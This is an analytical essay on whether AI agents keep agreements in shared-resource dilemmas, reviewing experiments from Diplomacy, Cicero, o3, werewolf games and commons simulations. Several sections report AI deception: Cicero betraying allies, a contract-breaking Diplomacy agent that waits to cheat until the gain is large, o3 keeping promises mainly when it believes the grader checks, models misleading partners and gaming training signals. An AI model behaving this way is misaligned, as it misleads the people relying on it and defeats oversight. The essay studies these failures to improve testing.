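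A machine can also write a promise that a person then has to keep. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues let some participants in a trust game send promises written by ChatGPT. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, people used these promises more often than human-written ones, but recipients believed each one less. Overall trust and efficiency were about the same as with human messages. The sender was still a person who could feel guilty, so recipients were presumably unsure how much the sender meant words that had taken no effort to write.

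### When the machine breaks its word

Few of these experiments show what happens after a machine breaks a promise, because the machines rarely broke one. Anwar and Georgalos's participants played 882 games in which they could chat with the AI, and the AI was the first to defect in only about 20. Those are too few cases to tell whether people would forgive the AI, retaliate or stop believing anything it said.

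Wang and colleagues' selfish agents often broke promises, and people cooperated with them least. But people had a new partner every round, so this measures how they treat a type of machine they have learned to distrust. It doesn't show whether an apology or a period of good conduct would repair a relationship with one machine. On the lake, the same five fishers meet every month, so repair matters a great deal.

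### Sharing a lake with machines

Nearly all of these games had two players and no stock that could run out. In a group, a person who takes advantage of a machine usually harms other people as well. Suppose a fisher feels guilty towards people but not at all towards machines. In the earlier example, with three months left and everyone counting on the agreed rule, taking 20 tons once gained the fisher 4 tons and cost each of the others 6. The guilt weight needed to prevent this depends on how many of the others are people:

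| People among the other four fishers | Guilt weight that prevents overfishing |
|---|---|
| 4 | above 1/6 |
| 3 | above 2/9 |
| 2 | above 1/3 |
| 1 | above 2/3 |
| 0 | none is enough |

Replacing one person with a machine makes little difference, but replacing most of the people could remove the restraint. The calculation leaves out the machines' owners, who also lose fish. Thinking of them might restore some guilt, though perhaps not much. In one version of Karpus and colleagues' trust game, participants knew that the AI earned money for an institution and still exploited the AI.

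*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment that fits the upper rows. People played a common-fund game in groups that included a bot, which the researchers labelled as either a person or an AI. Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 over ten rounds, with only a few tokens' difference between the labels. The players saw only the group's combined results, and they couldn't give less to spite the AI without also hurting the people. The experiment did not test promises, and the fund could not run out.

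Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a common resource that could run down. Their AI decided how much each person received, and recipients could return some with interest or keep it all. The AI learned to allocate the resource in ways that encouraged people to sustain it. It managed the resource rather than competing for a share, and it made no promises.

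*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studied people and agents who shared a resource as equals. Each mixed group had 20 drivers, including 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents, who chose roads for 40 rounds. The drivers made no agreements, and the problem was congestion rather than depletion, because crowded roads recover at once. As the title indicates, people and agents responded to the same warning in opposite ways. A similar split on the lake could spoil an agreement that everyone meant to keep. If a message warned that the stock was low, the people might hurry to fish before the others did, while the agents cut their catch.

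## Training agents to keep their word directly

A developer who wants a fisher agent to stop at the 10 tons it promised could train it directly to keep its promises, without giving it guilt, a group to belong to or a reputation to lose. If that works, it refutes the third premise of the case against machine agreements, that nothing else can take the place of these human supports.

A developer could train a model to copy an agent that keeps its word, or reduce the model's reward whenever it goes back on an announcement. Training can also account for how other agents will respond.

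### Copying a moral agent's choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, wrote a formula for what a moral agent cares about and used it to work out what such an agent would do in simple games, along with the reasoning behind each choice. They then changed GPT-4o's preferences by fine-tuning it on these examples, which means adjusting its weights until it tends to produce similar reasoning and choices.

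Their moral agent asks a question associated with Immanuel Kant: what if everyone acted as I do? In simplified form, it maximises

(1 − *κ*) × own payoff, given what it expects others to do + *κ* × own payoff if everyone does the same

In the example of five copies, each agent catches 40 tons by keeping to the rule, 44 by overfishing alone and 20 if everyone overfishes. This agent values overfishing at 44 − 24*κ*, which is less than 40 when *κ* is above one sixth. In the last month, no value of *κ* is high enough to prevent overfishing, for the same reason that matched copies empty the lake then.

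This formula has no term for a promise, so an agent that followed it would hold back just as much without one. But the method would work with other formulas. A developer could calculate the choices of an agent whose utility falls when it breaks its word, then train a model on pairs of examples that differ only in whether the agent had promised. Without such pairs, the model might learn to take 10 tons whether or not it had promised to.

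It's less clear that a model would learn the intended formula. Lu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models as two rival sellers setting prices. The moral model's prices changed least between instructions encouraging collusion and those encouraging competition, which is the kind of steadiness a promise-keeper needs. But it also charged the lowest prices, sometimes lower than two purely selfish rivals would charge. The formula seems to recommend high prices, since a seller that considers what it would earn if both charged the same price should want that price to be high. The model may have learned a general idea of decent behaviour, including towards customers, instead of the calculation.

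### A penalty in the reward

A reinforcement learner doesn't need examples. It could discover promise-keeping by trial and error if its monthly reward were

catch − *λ* × max(0, catch − limit)

The limit is the most the agent can take under its announcement, and *λ* is the penalty for each ton above it. The agent is not penalized for taking less.

A fisher that announces a limit of 10 tons and takes 20 exceeds its limit by 10 tons. With three months left, it gains 4 tons overall by doing so. The penalty is 10*λ*, so any weight *λ* above 0.4 removes the gain. In the final month the gain is 10 tons, so the weight has to exceed 1. If the training program detects only half the breaches, both thresholds double.

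A penalty proportional to the excess can deter large breaches that a small flat fine would not. A flat fine of 5 tons would stop the fisher from taking 20 tons, but not from taking the 60 tons the others leave, because emptying the lake would put the fisher 20 tons ahead before the fine. With three months left, each excess ton brings a net gain of 0.4 tons however many the fisher takes, so a penalty weight above 0.4 deters both small and large breaches.

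Like a guilt-averse learner, this agent could escape its penalty by announcing a very high catch. The training would therefore have to make it worthwhile to promise a modest one, for instance by including partners that limit their own catch only if the agent promises to do the same. Vague promises are as hard to score in training as they are to check on the lake. Developers usually have another model judge them, so the agent also learns from that model's mistakes.

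### Learning how others will respond

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained language models on two-player dilemmas using ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent's own payoff as its reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy, including some that had cooperated at first.

In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two agents share 10 coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If their claims total more than 10, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Over many rounds, the best arrangement is to reveal their hands honestly and let the winner take everything, which earns each agent an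 average of 50 points a round. After ordinary training, the agents revealed their hands honestly but both claimed all the coins, earning an average of 27.5 points each.

Rewarding both agents for their combined payoff raised this to 49.9, but these agents were easy to exploit. Against greedy opponents, they earned 17.5 points while the opponents earned 50.6.

Advantage Alignment changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out for an agent than its usual result. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses, roughly,

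own advantage now + *β* × sum of own past advantages × partner's advantage now

The full version gives recent rounds more weight. Suppose giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and *β* is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training makes the agent more likely to give up the coins. If they add up to −2, the total is −4 and training makes it less likely to do so. The agent therefore learns to give up coins when things have gone well for it and to stop when they haven't.

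Agents trained this way earned 41.6 points with each other. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 points to their opponents' 30.0, so they were only slightly exploited. When Piche and colleagues set *β* to zero and kept everything else the same, every run ended with greedy agents. They also trained a new selfish learner against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, and it learned to cooperate because greed earned it fewer points.

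The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and training broke down completely on Olmo 3, a model from another family. The successful agents also took advantage of partners that always cooperated, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. Their restraint seems to depend partly on what the partner might do in return, so they may be less likely to keep a promise to someone who can't retaliate.

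### Contracts in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players need agreements but can also profit from breaking them. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then submit their moves simultaneously, and the rules don't enforce their agreements.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that were trained on a version of Diplomacy with no talking and then allowed to agree on simple contracts. A contract limited what two players could do on the next turn. Some agents always kept their contracts because their software gave forbidden moves zero probability. These agents won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate.

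The third premise is false in this narrow setting, because these agents kept their word every time without guilt, group identity or concern for their reputation. The same rule would be much harder to apply to a promise in English, since the software would first have to work out which actions the promise forbids.

Agents that kept every contract were also easy to exploit, and agents that broke a contract whenever they found a better move won two to three times as often. Kramár and colleagues tried two defences, both of which lasted for the rest of the game. In the first, an agent stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with it. In the second, which worked better, the agent chose moves that raised its own chance of winning and lowered the contract-breaker's. When most players punished in this second way, the contract-breakers won less often than the punishers.

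The researchers then built a more patient cheat, which kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large and the other players had little power to retaliate. They tuned both thresholds so that the agent would win as often as possible against six punishers. It kept 99.7% or 99.8% of its contracts, depending on the contract type. With the simpler type, it first broke a contract around turn 82, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it cheated, but its overall advantage over the punishers was under 2%.

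This agent had no preference for keeping its word. Yet if its breaches had been spread evenly through the games, an inspector who checked 100 contracts would have had an 82% chance of finding none. The breaches came late, so an inspector who watched only the opening would have been even more likely to miss them. A high average rate of kept promises therefore does not reliably predict what an agent will do when breaking a promise would win it the game.

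### Cicero and changes of plan

Meta's Diplomacy agent, Cicero, negotiated in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games in 2022.

A planning program chose Cicero's moves, and a language model turned its plans into messages. To connect the two, the researchers labelled each message from a set of human games with the moves its sender seemed to be planning. They based the labels on players who had apparently told the truth. During a game, Cicero wrote each message to fit the moves it was planning at that moment. But it recalculated the plan every time it sent or received a message, and it played the latest version at the end of the turn.

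A fisher that worked this way might tell the others that it plans to take 10 tons. If another fisher then hinted at taking 20, the first might recalculate and take 20 as well. Its announcement was sincere because it matched the plan at the time, but it wasn't a commitment, since the fisher could change the plan as freely as if it had said nothing.

Cicero did slightly favour moves that were consistent with its conversations. When it chose its final move, it gave each option a bonus of 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that a person would make that move after the same conversation. If the conversation made the agreed move 100 times as likely as a betrayal, the bonus favoured the agreed move by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Assuming that the planner valued outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, a betrayal that improved Cicero's expected result by 0.02 would still have scored higher.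 Bakhtin and colleagues gave conversations more weight when Cicero predicted other players' moves than when it chose its own. Cicero also did not account for how its messages might affect its relationships later in the game.

*AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it engaged in premeditated deception, rather than just changing its mind, and betrayed allies once they were no longer useful. Cicero's design was supposed to prevent planned lies, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some messages contradicted its plans. In a small test, the filter for such messages caught only 65% of them.

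*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured broken commitments in 24 further games between Cicero and people. Broken commitments appeared in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected other people.

These rates are rough because only about half of the breaches the automatic detector flagged were real, and many of the messages contained no commitment to break. The detector also counted any change of plan the player didn't announce, so it couldn't distinguish lying from replanning. Cicero was probably no less reliable than its human opponents, but that is a low standard in a game where players expect betrayal.

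A designer could fix much of this by including past announcements in the planner's calculation. With the penalty described earlier and a weight above 0.4, the fisher could still recalculate after hearing about the 20-ton catch, but the new plan would no longer look better than the announced one. The designer could also require the agent to warn the others before it breaks an announcement. These changes might also help with language models, since many of the announcements that GPT-5.2 broke in the July experiment had matched its private plans.

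### Behaving for the grader

A penalty for broken promises works only when someone or something detects the breach, so an agent might learn to keep promises only when it expects to be checked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in two versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, one from an early stage of reinforcement learning and one from a late stage.

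The researchers changed what each copy of the model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They reversed these preferences for another copy. Each copy then received a programming task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

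| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A tester who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the late version had learned to keep its word. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. The model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference in harmless choices as training went on, such as which quotation marks to use in code.

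The exact rates depend on the method, because the documents discussed honesty at length and probably made the models more honest overall. The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set. But that can't easily explain why the gap between the two sets grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Penalising broken promises in training could produce an agent that keeps its word under inspection but overfishes when it believes nobody is comparing its catch with its announcement.

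### Persuasion and shortcuts

An agent can also benefit from breaking a promise that others believe, so training might make it more persuasive instead of more reliable. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on games in which players hide their roles. In one game, a player secretly on the werewolf's side tries to turn the vote against someone else. When the reward depended on how the other players voted, all five models got better at this, by about 2% to 29%. A reward based only on winning or losing improved the models much less reliably.

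Agents can also learn to deceive without being rewarded for persuasion. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its own payoff against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins, and the larger model accepted this. A fishing agent rewarded for its catch could similarly learn to make persuasive promises that it doesn't keep. Rewarding the agent for how much others cut their catches after hearing its promises would be even riskier.

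Training can also produce the right results without teaching agents to keep their promises. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can pay to discover a hidden danger to its partner and then warn it. Optimising the instructions of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, raised the pair's success rate from 22% to 100%, but the model went from checking for the danger 51% of the time to 0.3%. The most attractive option had always been the dangerous one, so the agents could succeed by avoiding it. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when it was reversed. Similarly, a fisher trained only on promises of 10 tons may learn to take 10 tons regardless of what it promised.

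### Promises that should be broken

An agent can also be too faithful to its promises. Suppose five fishers each promise to deliver 10 tons of fish to a local market, and disease then cuts the lake's stock to 40 tons. Keeping all five promises would take 50 tons, more than the lake contains. The penalty for exceeding a limit doesn't apply here, because the promise sets a minimum catch. A general penalty for breaking one's word would push the fishers to empty the lake.

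Promises can also harm outsiders. Two of the five fishers might promise each other to take 15 tons each, at the expense of the other three, or sellers might agree to keep prices high. An agent that always keeps its word would reliably carry out such agreements. Developers therefore have to decide which promises an agent should refuse to make, as well as which ones it should keep.

Allowing exceptions is also risky, because an agent rewarded for catching fish could learn to treat every price rise as an emergency. It would be safer to tie exceptions to something the other fishers can check, such as the size of the stock, and to require the agent to tell them before it acts. The training examples would need to include both real emergencies and tempting excuses, so that the agent can't do well by treating them alike.

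### How to test a trained promise-keeper

A convincing test would give an agent the same choice with and without a promise, while varying four conditions:

| Condition | Variation on the lake | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Breaking the promise gains anything from 1 ton to 50 | Keeping only cheap promises |
| Observation | The agent believes that a grader will, or won't, compare its catch with its promise | Behaving for the grader |
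| Partner | A person, a copy, a stranger, or someone who can't retaliate | Keeping promises only to the powerful |
| Time since the promise | The agent acts at once, or after many messages and changes of circumstance | Replanning or forgetting |

The stakes have to range from below to above the point where doing the right thing leaves the agent worse off. In another of Malenfant's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped its partner when the cost was just above its own share of the benefit, and always helped when the cost was just below. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping left it worse off. If the cost had always been low, the two models would have looked equally generous. Yet when both agents were free to choose, Fable 5 almost stopped helping at a fairly low cost, so even a strong result may not carry over to a slightly different situation.

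Observation is harder to vary, because an agent told that nobody is watching may suspect a test. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the instructions.

The partner also needs to be chosen carefully. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) put nine models in situations where acting morally cost them money, including one where two business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings honestly. Across these situations, the models acted morally between 7.9% and 76.3% of the time, and some were influenced by whether their partner cooperated. If a fisher on the lake overfishes after its partner has done so, it has broken its promise only if the promise didn't depend on the partner's restraint. The test's designers therefore have to decide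 beforehand which kind of promise the agent is making.

Researchers could test the effect of time by adding messages that make the promise less advantageous to keep but don't cancel it. The promise should stay in the agent's visible text in some runs, and the agent should have to look it up in others. An agent that breaks its promise only when it has to look it up needs better records, while one that breaks it with the promise in view has the same weakness as Cicero.

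Researchers would also have to vary these conditions together. The patient cheat in Diplomacy broke its contracts only when the gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate. A tester who changed one condition at a time could have missed every breach.

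## Whether agreement without these mechanisms is worse than silence

An unreliable agreement may do no harm, even though the case against machine agreements ends with the claim that they mislead whoever trusts them. If five fishers agree to take 10 tons each and none of them expects the others to comply, they are no worse off than if they had never talked. Talk does harm when listeners trust an agreement more than they should and drop some other protection because of it. On the lake, that protection could be a catch quota, an inspector at the dock, or a fisher's refusal to count on fish that others might take.

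Researchers can test both parts of this claim by comparing how often listeners expect speakers to keep their word with how often speakers do, and by checking whether listeners give up more protection after talking than after silence.

### What misplaced trust costs

Here is an invented example. A fisher can either rely on an agreement or guard against overuse. Relying yields 6 points if the others keep the agreement and costs 12 if they break it, while guarding yields 0 either way. If the others keep the agreement with probability *q*, relying is worth on average

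6*q* − 12(1 − *q*) = 18*q* − 12

Relying on the agreement has a positive expected gain only if *q* is above two thirds. A fisher who believes that *q* is 90% expects to gain 4.2 points by relying. If *q* is really 50%, the fisher loses 3 points on average. A fisher who would have guarded without the agreement is therefore worse off for having heard it.

A fisher who trusts too much doesn't always lose points. One who believes partners keep their word 90% of the time still gains 0.6 points if the true figure is 70%. Too little trust can also hurt, because a fisher who guards against partners who keep their word 90% of the time misses out on 4.2 points.

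Talk can make the others behave better and still hurt the listener. Suppose they would hold back 30% of the time without talking, and the fisher knows this and guards. After a discussion they hold back 60% of the time, but the fisher expects 90% and relies on them. The fisher's average payoff falls from 0 to −1.2 points. An experiment that measures only cooperation would miss this loss.

The fisher could also rely on the agreement while checking the others' catches. Suppose checking uses up 1 point and reduces the loss from a breach from 12 points to 3. With the check, the fisher gains 5 points if the agreement holds and loses 4 if it doesn't. If the true chance that it holds is 50%, the fisher gains 0.5 points on average with the check and loses 3 without it. But a fisher who believes the chance is 90% expects 4.1 points with the check and 4.2 without it, so skips the check and ends up 3.5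 points worse off on average.

### Listeners who believe too much

Language models seem too inclined to believe what they are told. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested 40 set-ups of openly available models on messages from Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which players accuse one another. Models that already trusted the accuser tended to accept the accusation without considering that the accuser might be mistaken or lying. Models that distrusted the accuser still shifted somewhat towards the accusation. Accusations differ from promises, but a fisher that treated promises the same way would give some weight to "ten tons" even from a known cheat.

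*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports that talking face to face raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. Roughly 74% of that increase, or about 41 points, came from people working out who was cooperative and acting accordingly. The other 15 points or so came from promises and from feeling closer to the other person. A language model can write an equally warm message whether or not it is going to cooperate, so its listeners may have much less evidence of what it will do.

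Ufeoshi and colleagues published an exchange in which Claude proposed that both agents cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation. That looks more like confusion than deceit, but it would still mislead a partner who took the description literally. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such exchanges occur.

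There is less evidence about whether listeners then give up their safeguards. None of the experiments with language models gave listeners a safeguard and measured whether talk led them to give it up.

### Announcements that lowered cooperation

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a study of people, *Liar, Liar* (Wilson and Sell, 1997), in which groups of six repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Wilson and Sell varied whether participants could announce a contribution beforehand and whether they could see others' past behavior. Participants contributed less when they could do both. Wilson and Sell took this as a sign that distrust develops quickly in groups. Participants can use the record to see which announcements were false, and may cut their own contributions when they find that others have lied.

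These announcements were only numbers, one before each decision, so nobody could explain the problem, propose a plan or complain about a cheat. Bochet and Putterman (2004), in *Not Just Babble*, studied this kind of signal more closely. Their groups of four played ten rounds and could revise their announced numbers for up to 90 seconds before deciding. On average, they contributed about as much as silent groups, though some cooperated more than the best silent groups. Others cooperated less than the worst silent groups because members announced high contributions and then gave little.

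Bochet and Putterman also let some participants promise to contribute a specific amount, after telling them that the promise was not binding. Promises significantly raised both contributions and earnings in groups whose members could pay to reduce one another's earnings, but not in groups without that option. Richer conversation seems to depend less on such punishment. In an earlier experiment that they describe, face-to-face talk worked so well that adding punishment did not improve results further, and an anonymous chat room worked nearly as well as talking in person.

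Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011), in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, tested whether public commitments would help. They put 180 students into groups of four, in which random pairs played a prisoner's dilemma each round. Both players earned 25 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the partner earned 5. Each round had a 95% chance of leading to another, so full cooperation was sustainable in theory. Players saw their group's choices but not who had made them.

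Some groups could not communicate, some could announce "cooperate", "defect" or "not sure", and a few could chat freely. In the pledge condition, an announcement lasted four rounds, and any player could spend 1 point on an audit. An audit took 10 points from everyone whose choice contradicted their announcement. Players who had said "not sure" were exempt.

| Condition | Cooperated in the first round | Announcements of cooperation, as a share of all messages | Cooperated right after announcing it |
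|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 70.5% | – | – |
| One message before every round | 78.0% | 61% | 64% |
| Messages revised up to three times | 76.5% | 83% | 75% |
| Pledges with audits | 65.0% | 32% | 89% |
| Free chat | 100% | – | – |

Pledges were far more reliable than ordinary messages, but people made only about half as many of them. Pledgers were easy to exploit. In an audited round, a pledger did best by cooperating even against someone sure to defect, because cooperating earned 5 points while defecting earned 10 points minus a 10-point penalty. A player could therefore say "not sure", pay for an audit to give pledgers a reason to cooperate, and defect against them. Defectors who had said "not sure" made 46% of all audit requests, compared with 34% for pledgers who cooperated.

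It is less certain whether pledges reduced cooperation or merely failed to raise it. In a regression on individual choices, cooperation was about 26 percentage points lower in groups that made pledges than in silent groups. All four members also cooperated at once less often in the groups with pledges. But a direct comparison of the groups' average cooperation found no significant difference. The regression gives more weight to long games, which may explain why the results differ.

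This harm also differs from the one in the argument against machines. People were right to believe the pledges, but those pledges bound only the players who made them. The same problem could arise when two agents trained to keep their word share a lake with three that answer "not sure". Conditional promises would help, because an agent that promises to take 10 tons only if everyone else does the same isn't bound when the others refuse.

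With free chat, the students cooperated almost all the time, over 30 percentage points more than in any other condition. Every chat group discussed a plan for cooperating, though only 40% discussed how to punish a defector. The evidence of harm among people therefore comes from communication limited to numbers or fixed menus. Language-model agents can converse freely, so their communication is closer in format to the students' chat, but their reasons for keeping or breaking an agreement may be quite different.

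### A possible case of harm among language models

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, compared public and private talk among language models. Five agents running on the same model each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool. Averaged over six models, agents contributed something in 59% of cases without talk, 70% with only private messages, and 92% with public messages.

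Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to do worse with private messages than in silence, contributing in 31.5% of cases rather than 55.5%. This would be the clearest example of harm among artificial agents, but the result is probably too noisy to rely on. Each set-up ran only five times, and in another experiment in the same paper, silent Gemini groups contributed in 96% of cases under what seem to be identical conditions. The gap between the two silent results is larger than the apparent effect of private messages.

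Private promises carry a simpler risk, since outsiders can't compare them with what happens later. When the same researchers added a manager elected by the group, agents privately offered each other votes in exchange for rewards. Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that could be followed from start to finish.

### What silence can't provide

Discussion can give agents facts that are useful even if nobody keeps a promise. GovSim agents, for example, seem to have learned the sustainable harvest from their discussions. A fisher who hears that the lake can support a catch of 10 tons per fisher can check the arithmetic without trusting whoever did it.

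Talking also lets agents learn each other's plans, which matters most when nobody gains by lying about them. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested groups of four different models in a Stag Hunt, where hunting the stag pays only if the others join in. One-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. This was a pilot study, and a hunter has much less reason to mislead its partners than a fisher does.

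The results are also encouraging in some games where agents have a real temptation to defect. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, four small models played four kinds of two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma. Agents switched between their two options in 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% with them. Average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round, depending on the game, on a scale from 0 to 5.

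Two of the four models account for most of the change. When they couldn't talk, they mostly alternated between cooperating and defecting, often in step with each other. Regular alternation is also predictable, so less switching doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to rely on. But the higher payoffs suggest that talk helped many pairs settle on cooperation rather than just repeat their earlier choices.

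Agents may also fail to discuss the most damaging actions, so a group can keep every agreement it makes and still be harmed. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had groups of five simulated players maintain a shared system on Mars while pursuing their own goals. Groups survived 81% of the time when they could hold meetings and 71% when they couldn't. The players often discussed spending on the shared system but rarely discussed the "dirty cards" that harmed it.

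An announcement also lets others check whether an agent does what it said it would. If a fisher announces 10 tons and takes 20, the others learn how far to trust its announcements, whereas if it had said nothing, they would learn only the size of its catch. In the invented example, a listener who finds that a partner keeps only half its agreements can start guarding and stop losing 3 points a month.

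The same kind of record preceded the fall in contributions in Wilson and Sell's experiment. The participants' distrust may well have been justified, but they could act on it only by contributing less, which hurt everyone in the group. Fishers sharing the lake have the same problem if they protect themselves by catching the fish before others do. If they can enforce a quota or inspect catches instead, they can act on their distrust without emptying the lake.

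### Announced attacks and a shared biosphere

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, June 2026) compared language models with and without announcements in a game of up to 40 turns. The 20 agents, all running on GPT-5-mini, each had polluting industry, green industry and weapons, and could attack one neighbour per turn to steal its industry. Polluting industry and large arsenals used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out.

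In some runs, agents could declare which neighbour they would attack next turn, if any. They did not declare how much of the biosphere they would use, so these were not promises of restraint in the usual sense. The researchers had also misinformed the agents by telling them that green industry could regenerate the biosphere, which it could not. The table covers runs that began with a fairly large biosphere, in which agents could see their neighbours' resources:

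| Outcome | Without declarations | With declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the biosphere ran out | 40% | 7% |
| Biosphere remaining at the end | 26.2% | 42.3% |
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |
| Agents surviving | 65% | 35% |

Declarations made extinction much less likely, but they did not make the agents peaceful. Part of the improvement came from records of how truthful each neighbour had been, which agents also saw in half the runs with declarations. The biosphere never ran out in runs with those records, and it ran out in 13% of runs with declarations alone, still well below the 40% in silent runs. The published percentages are consistent with about 15 silent runs, six of them ending in extinction, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

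The large drop in survival is misleading because the 65% survival rate in silent runs must include some agents that were still alive when the biosphere ran out. Everyone loses when that happens, and it happened in 40% of the silent runs, so at most 60% of agents in those runs can really have survived. If survivors were spread evenly across the runs, about 39% of agents in silent runs survived with some biosphere left, compared with 33% where agents could make declarations.

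It is also unclear whether the agents protected the biosphere by coordinating. Battles destroy weapons on both sides, and an eliminated agent stops using the biosphere. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that declarations reorganised the conflict, leaving fewer agents and a better-preserved biosphere.

Agents made false declarations without anyone suggesting it. When their instructions didn't mention lying, 44% of declarations turned out to be false, and the figure rose to 65% when the instructions allowed it. Most of the false declarations were threats that the agent didn't carry out, or attacks on someone other than the announced target. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only about 0.4% to 2% of all declarations. (This doesn't show how often agents broke promises of peace, because they may not have made many.)

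More lying did not lead to worse results. In runs without records of truthfulness, permission to lie raised the remaining biosphere from 40% to 46% and the survival rate from 26% to 40%. An empty threat might make a neighbour waste effort on defence, but it does less damage than an attack after a promise of peace. The harm from false announcements depends on how listeners respond, so the rate of lying is a poor measure of it.

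The false information about regeneration limits how far the experiment's results apply to a real commons. An agreement to use more of the biosphere now and restore it later would have failed even if every agent had been sincere. Accurate information did not always help. When the biosphere was large, telling agents exactly how much remained reduced the share left at the end from 73% to 57%. Agents that learned there was plenty left seem to have become less careful. According to the paper's summary, this information reduced depletion, which doesn't match that result.

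### When talk is worse than silence

Whether talk does harm depends partly on who is listening. Agents that ignore each other's promises lose nothing by hearing them. A listener who knows how a particular model's words relate to its actions can gain from them even if the model is fairly dishonest. The danger is greater for listeners who simply believe what another model says, as Shi and colleagues think Llama did in their mixed groups, and for people who cooperate with a friendly AI whatever it does. A fisheries official who cancels inspections after reading that all the agents have agreed could put the shared fish stock at risk.

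The harm also depends on whether harvests are visible. In the invented example, a listener who thinks the agreement has a 90% chance of being kept each month, when the true chance is 50%, loses an average of 3 points a month, or 36 over a year, if breaches stay hidden. If breaches are visible and the listener starts guarding after the first one, the average loss for the year is about 6 points, because the listener gains 6 from an average of one month of compliance and then loses 12 in the breach. Visibility can also affect the speakers. In experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, three of the six models never made false announcements when everyone could see who the manager had punished and why, but sometimes did when punishment was anonymous. Qwen made them about 21% of the time in both conditions.

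Quotas make talk much safer if they stay in place. Under an enforced limit of 10 tons, a fisher who falsely promises to take 8 can take at most 2 tons more than promised. The fishers can still talk to share information and plan lower catches when the stock is down. Talk is worse than silence if the promise to take 8 tons persuades the group to abolish the limit and the fisher who made it then takes 20. Enforcement has to cover everyone, including people who make no promise, because Camera and colleagues' audits penalised broken pledges but not people who had refused to pledge.

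The speed of collapse determines how reliable an agreement has to be. If relying still yields 6 points when the agreement holds, and a breach costs *c* points, relying pays only when *q* is above *c*/(*c* + 6):

| Cost of a breach | How often others must keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| 3 points | more than 33% |
| 12 points | more than 67% |
| 54 points | more than 90% |
| 114 points | more than 95% |

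When the stock shrinks slowly, the fishers can notice a breach and repair most of the damage, as they did by cutting their catches to 6 tons after one of them took 20. Talk is then worth trying even with unreliable partners. But if one fisher can empty the lake in a single month, the others learn that the promise was false only when there are no fish left. With a loss of 114 points, a fisher who relies on agents that keep their word 90% of the time still loses 6 points on average, so fishers on such a lake should keep their quota even with agents this reliable.
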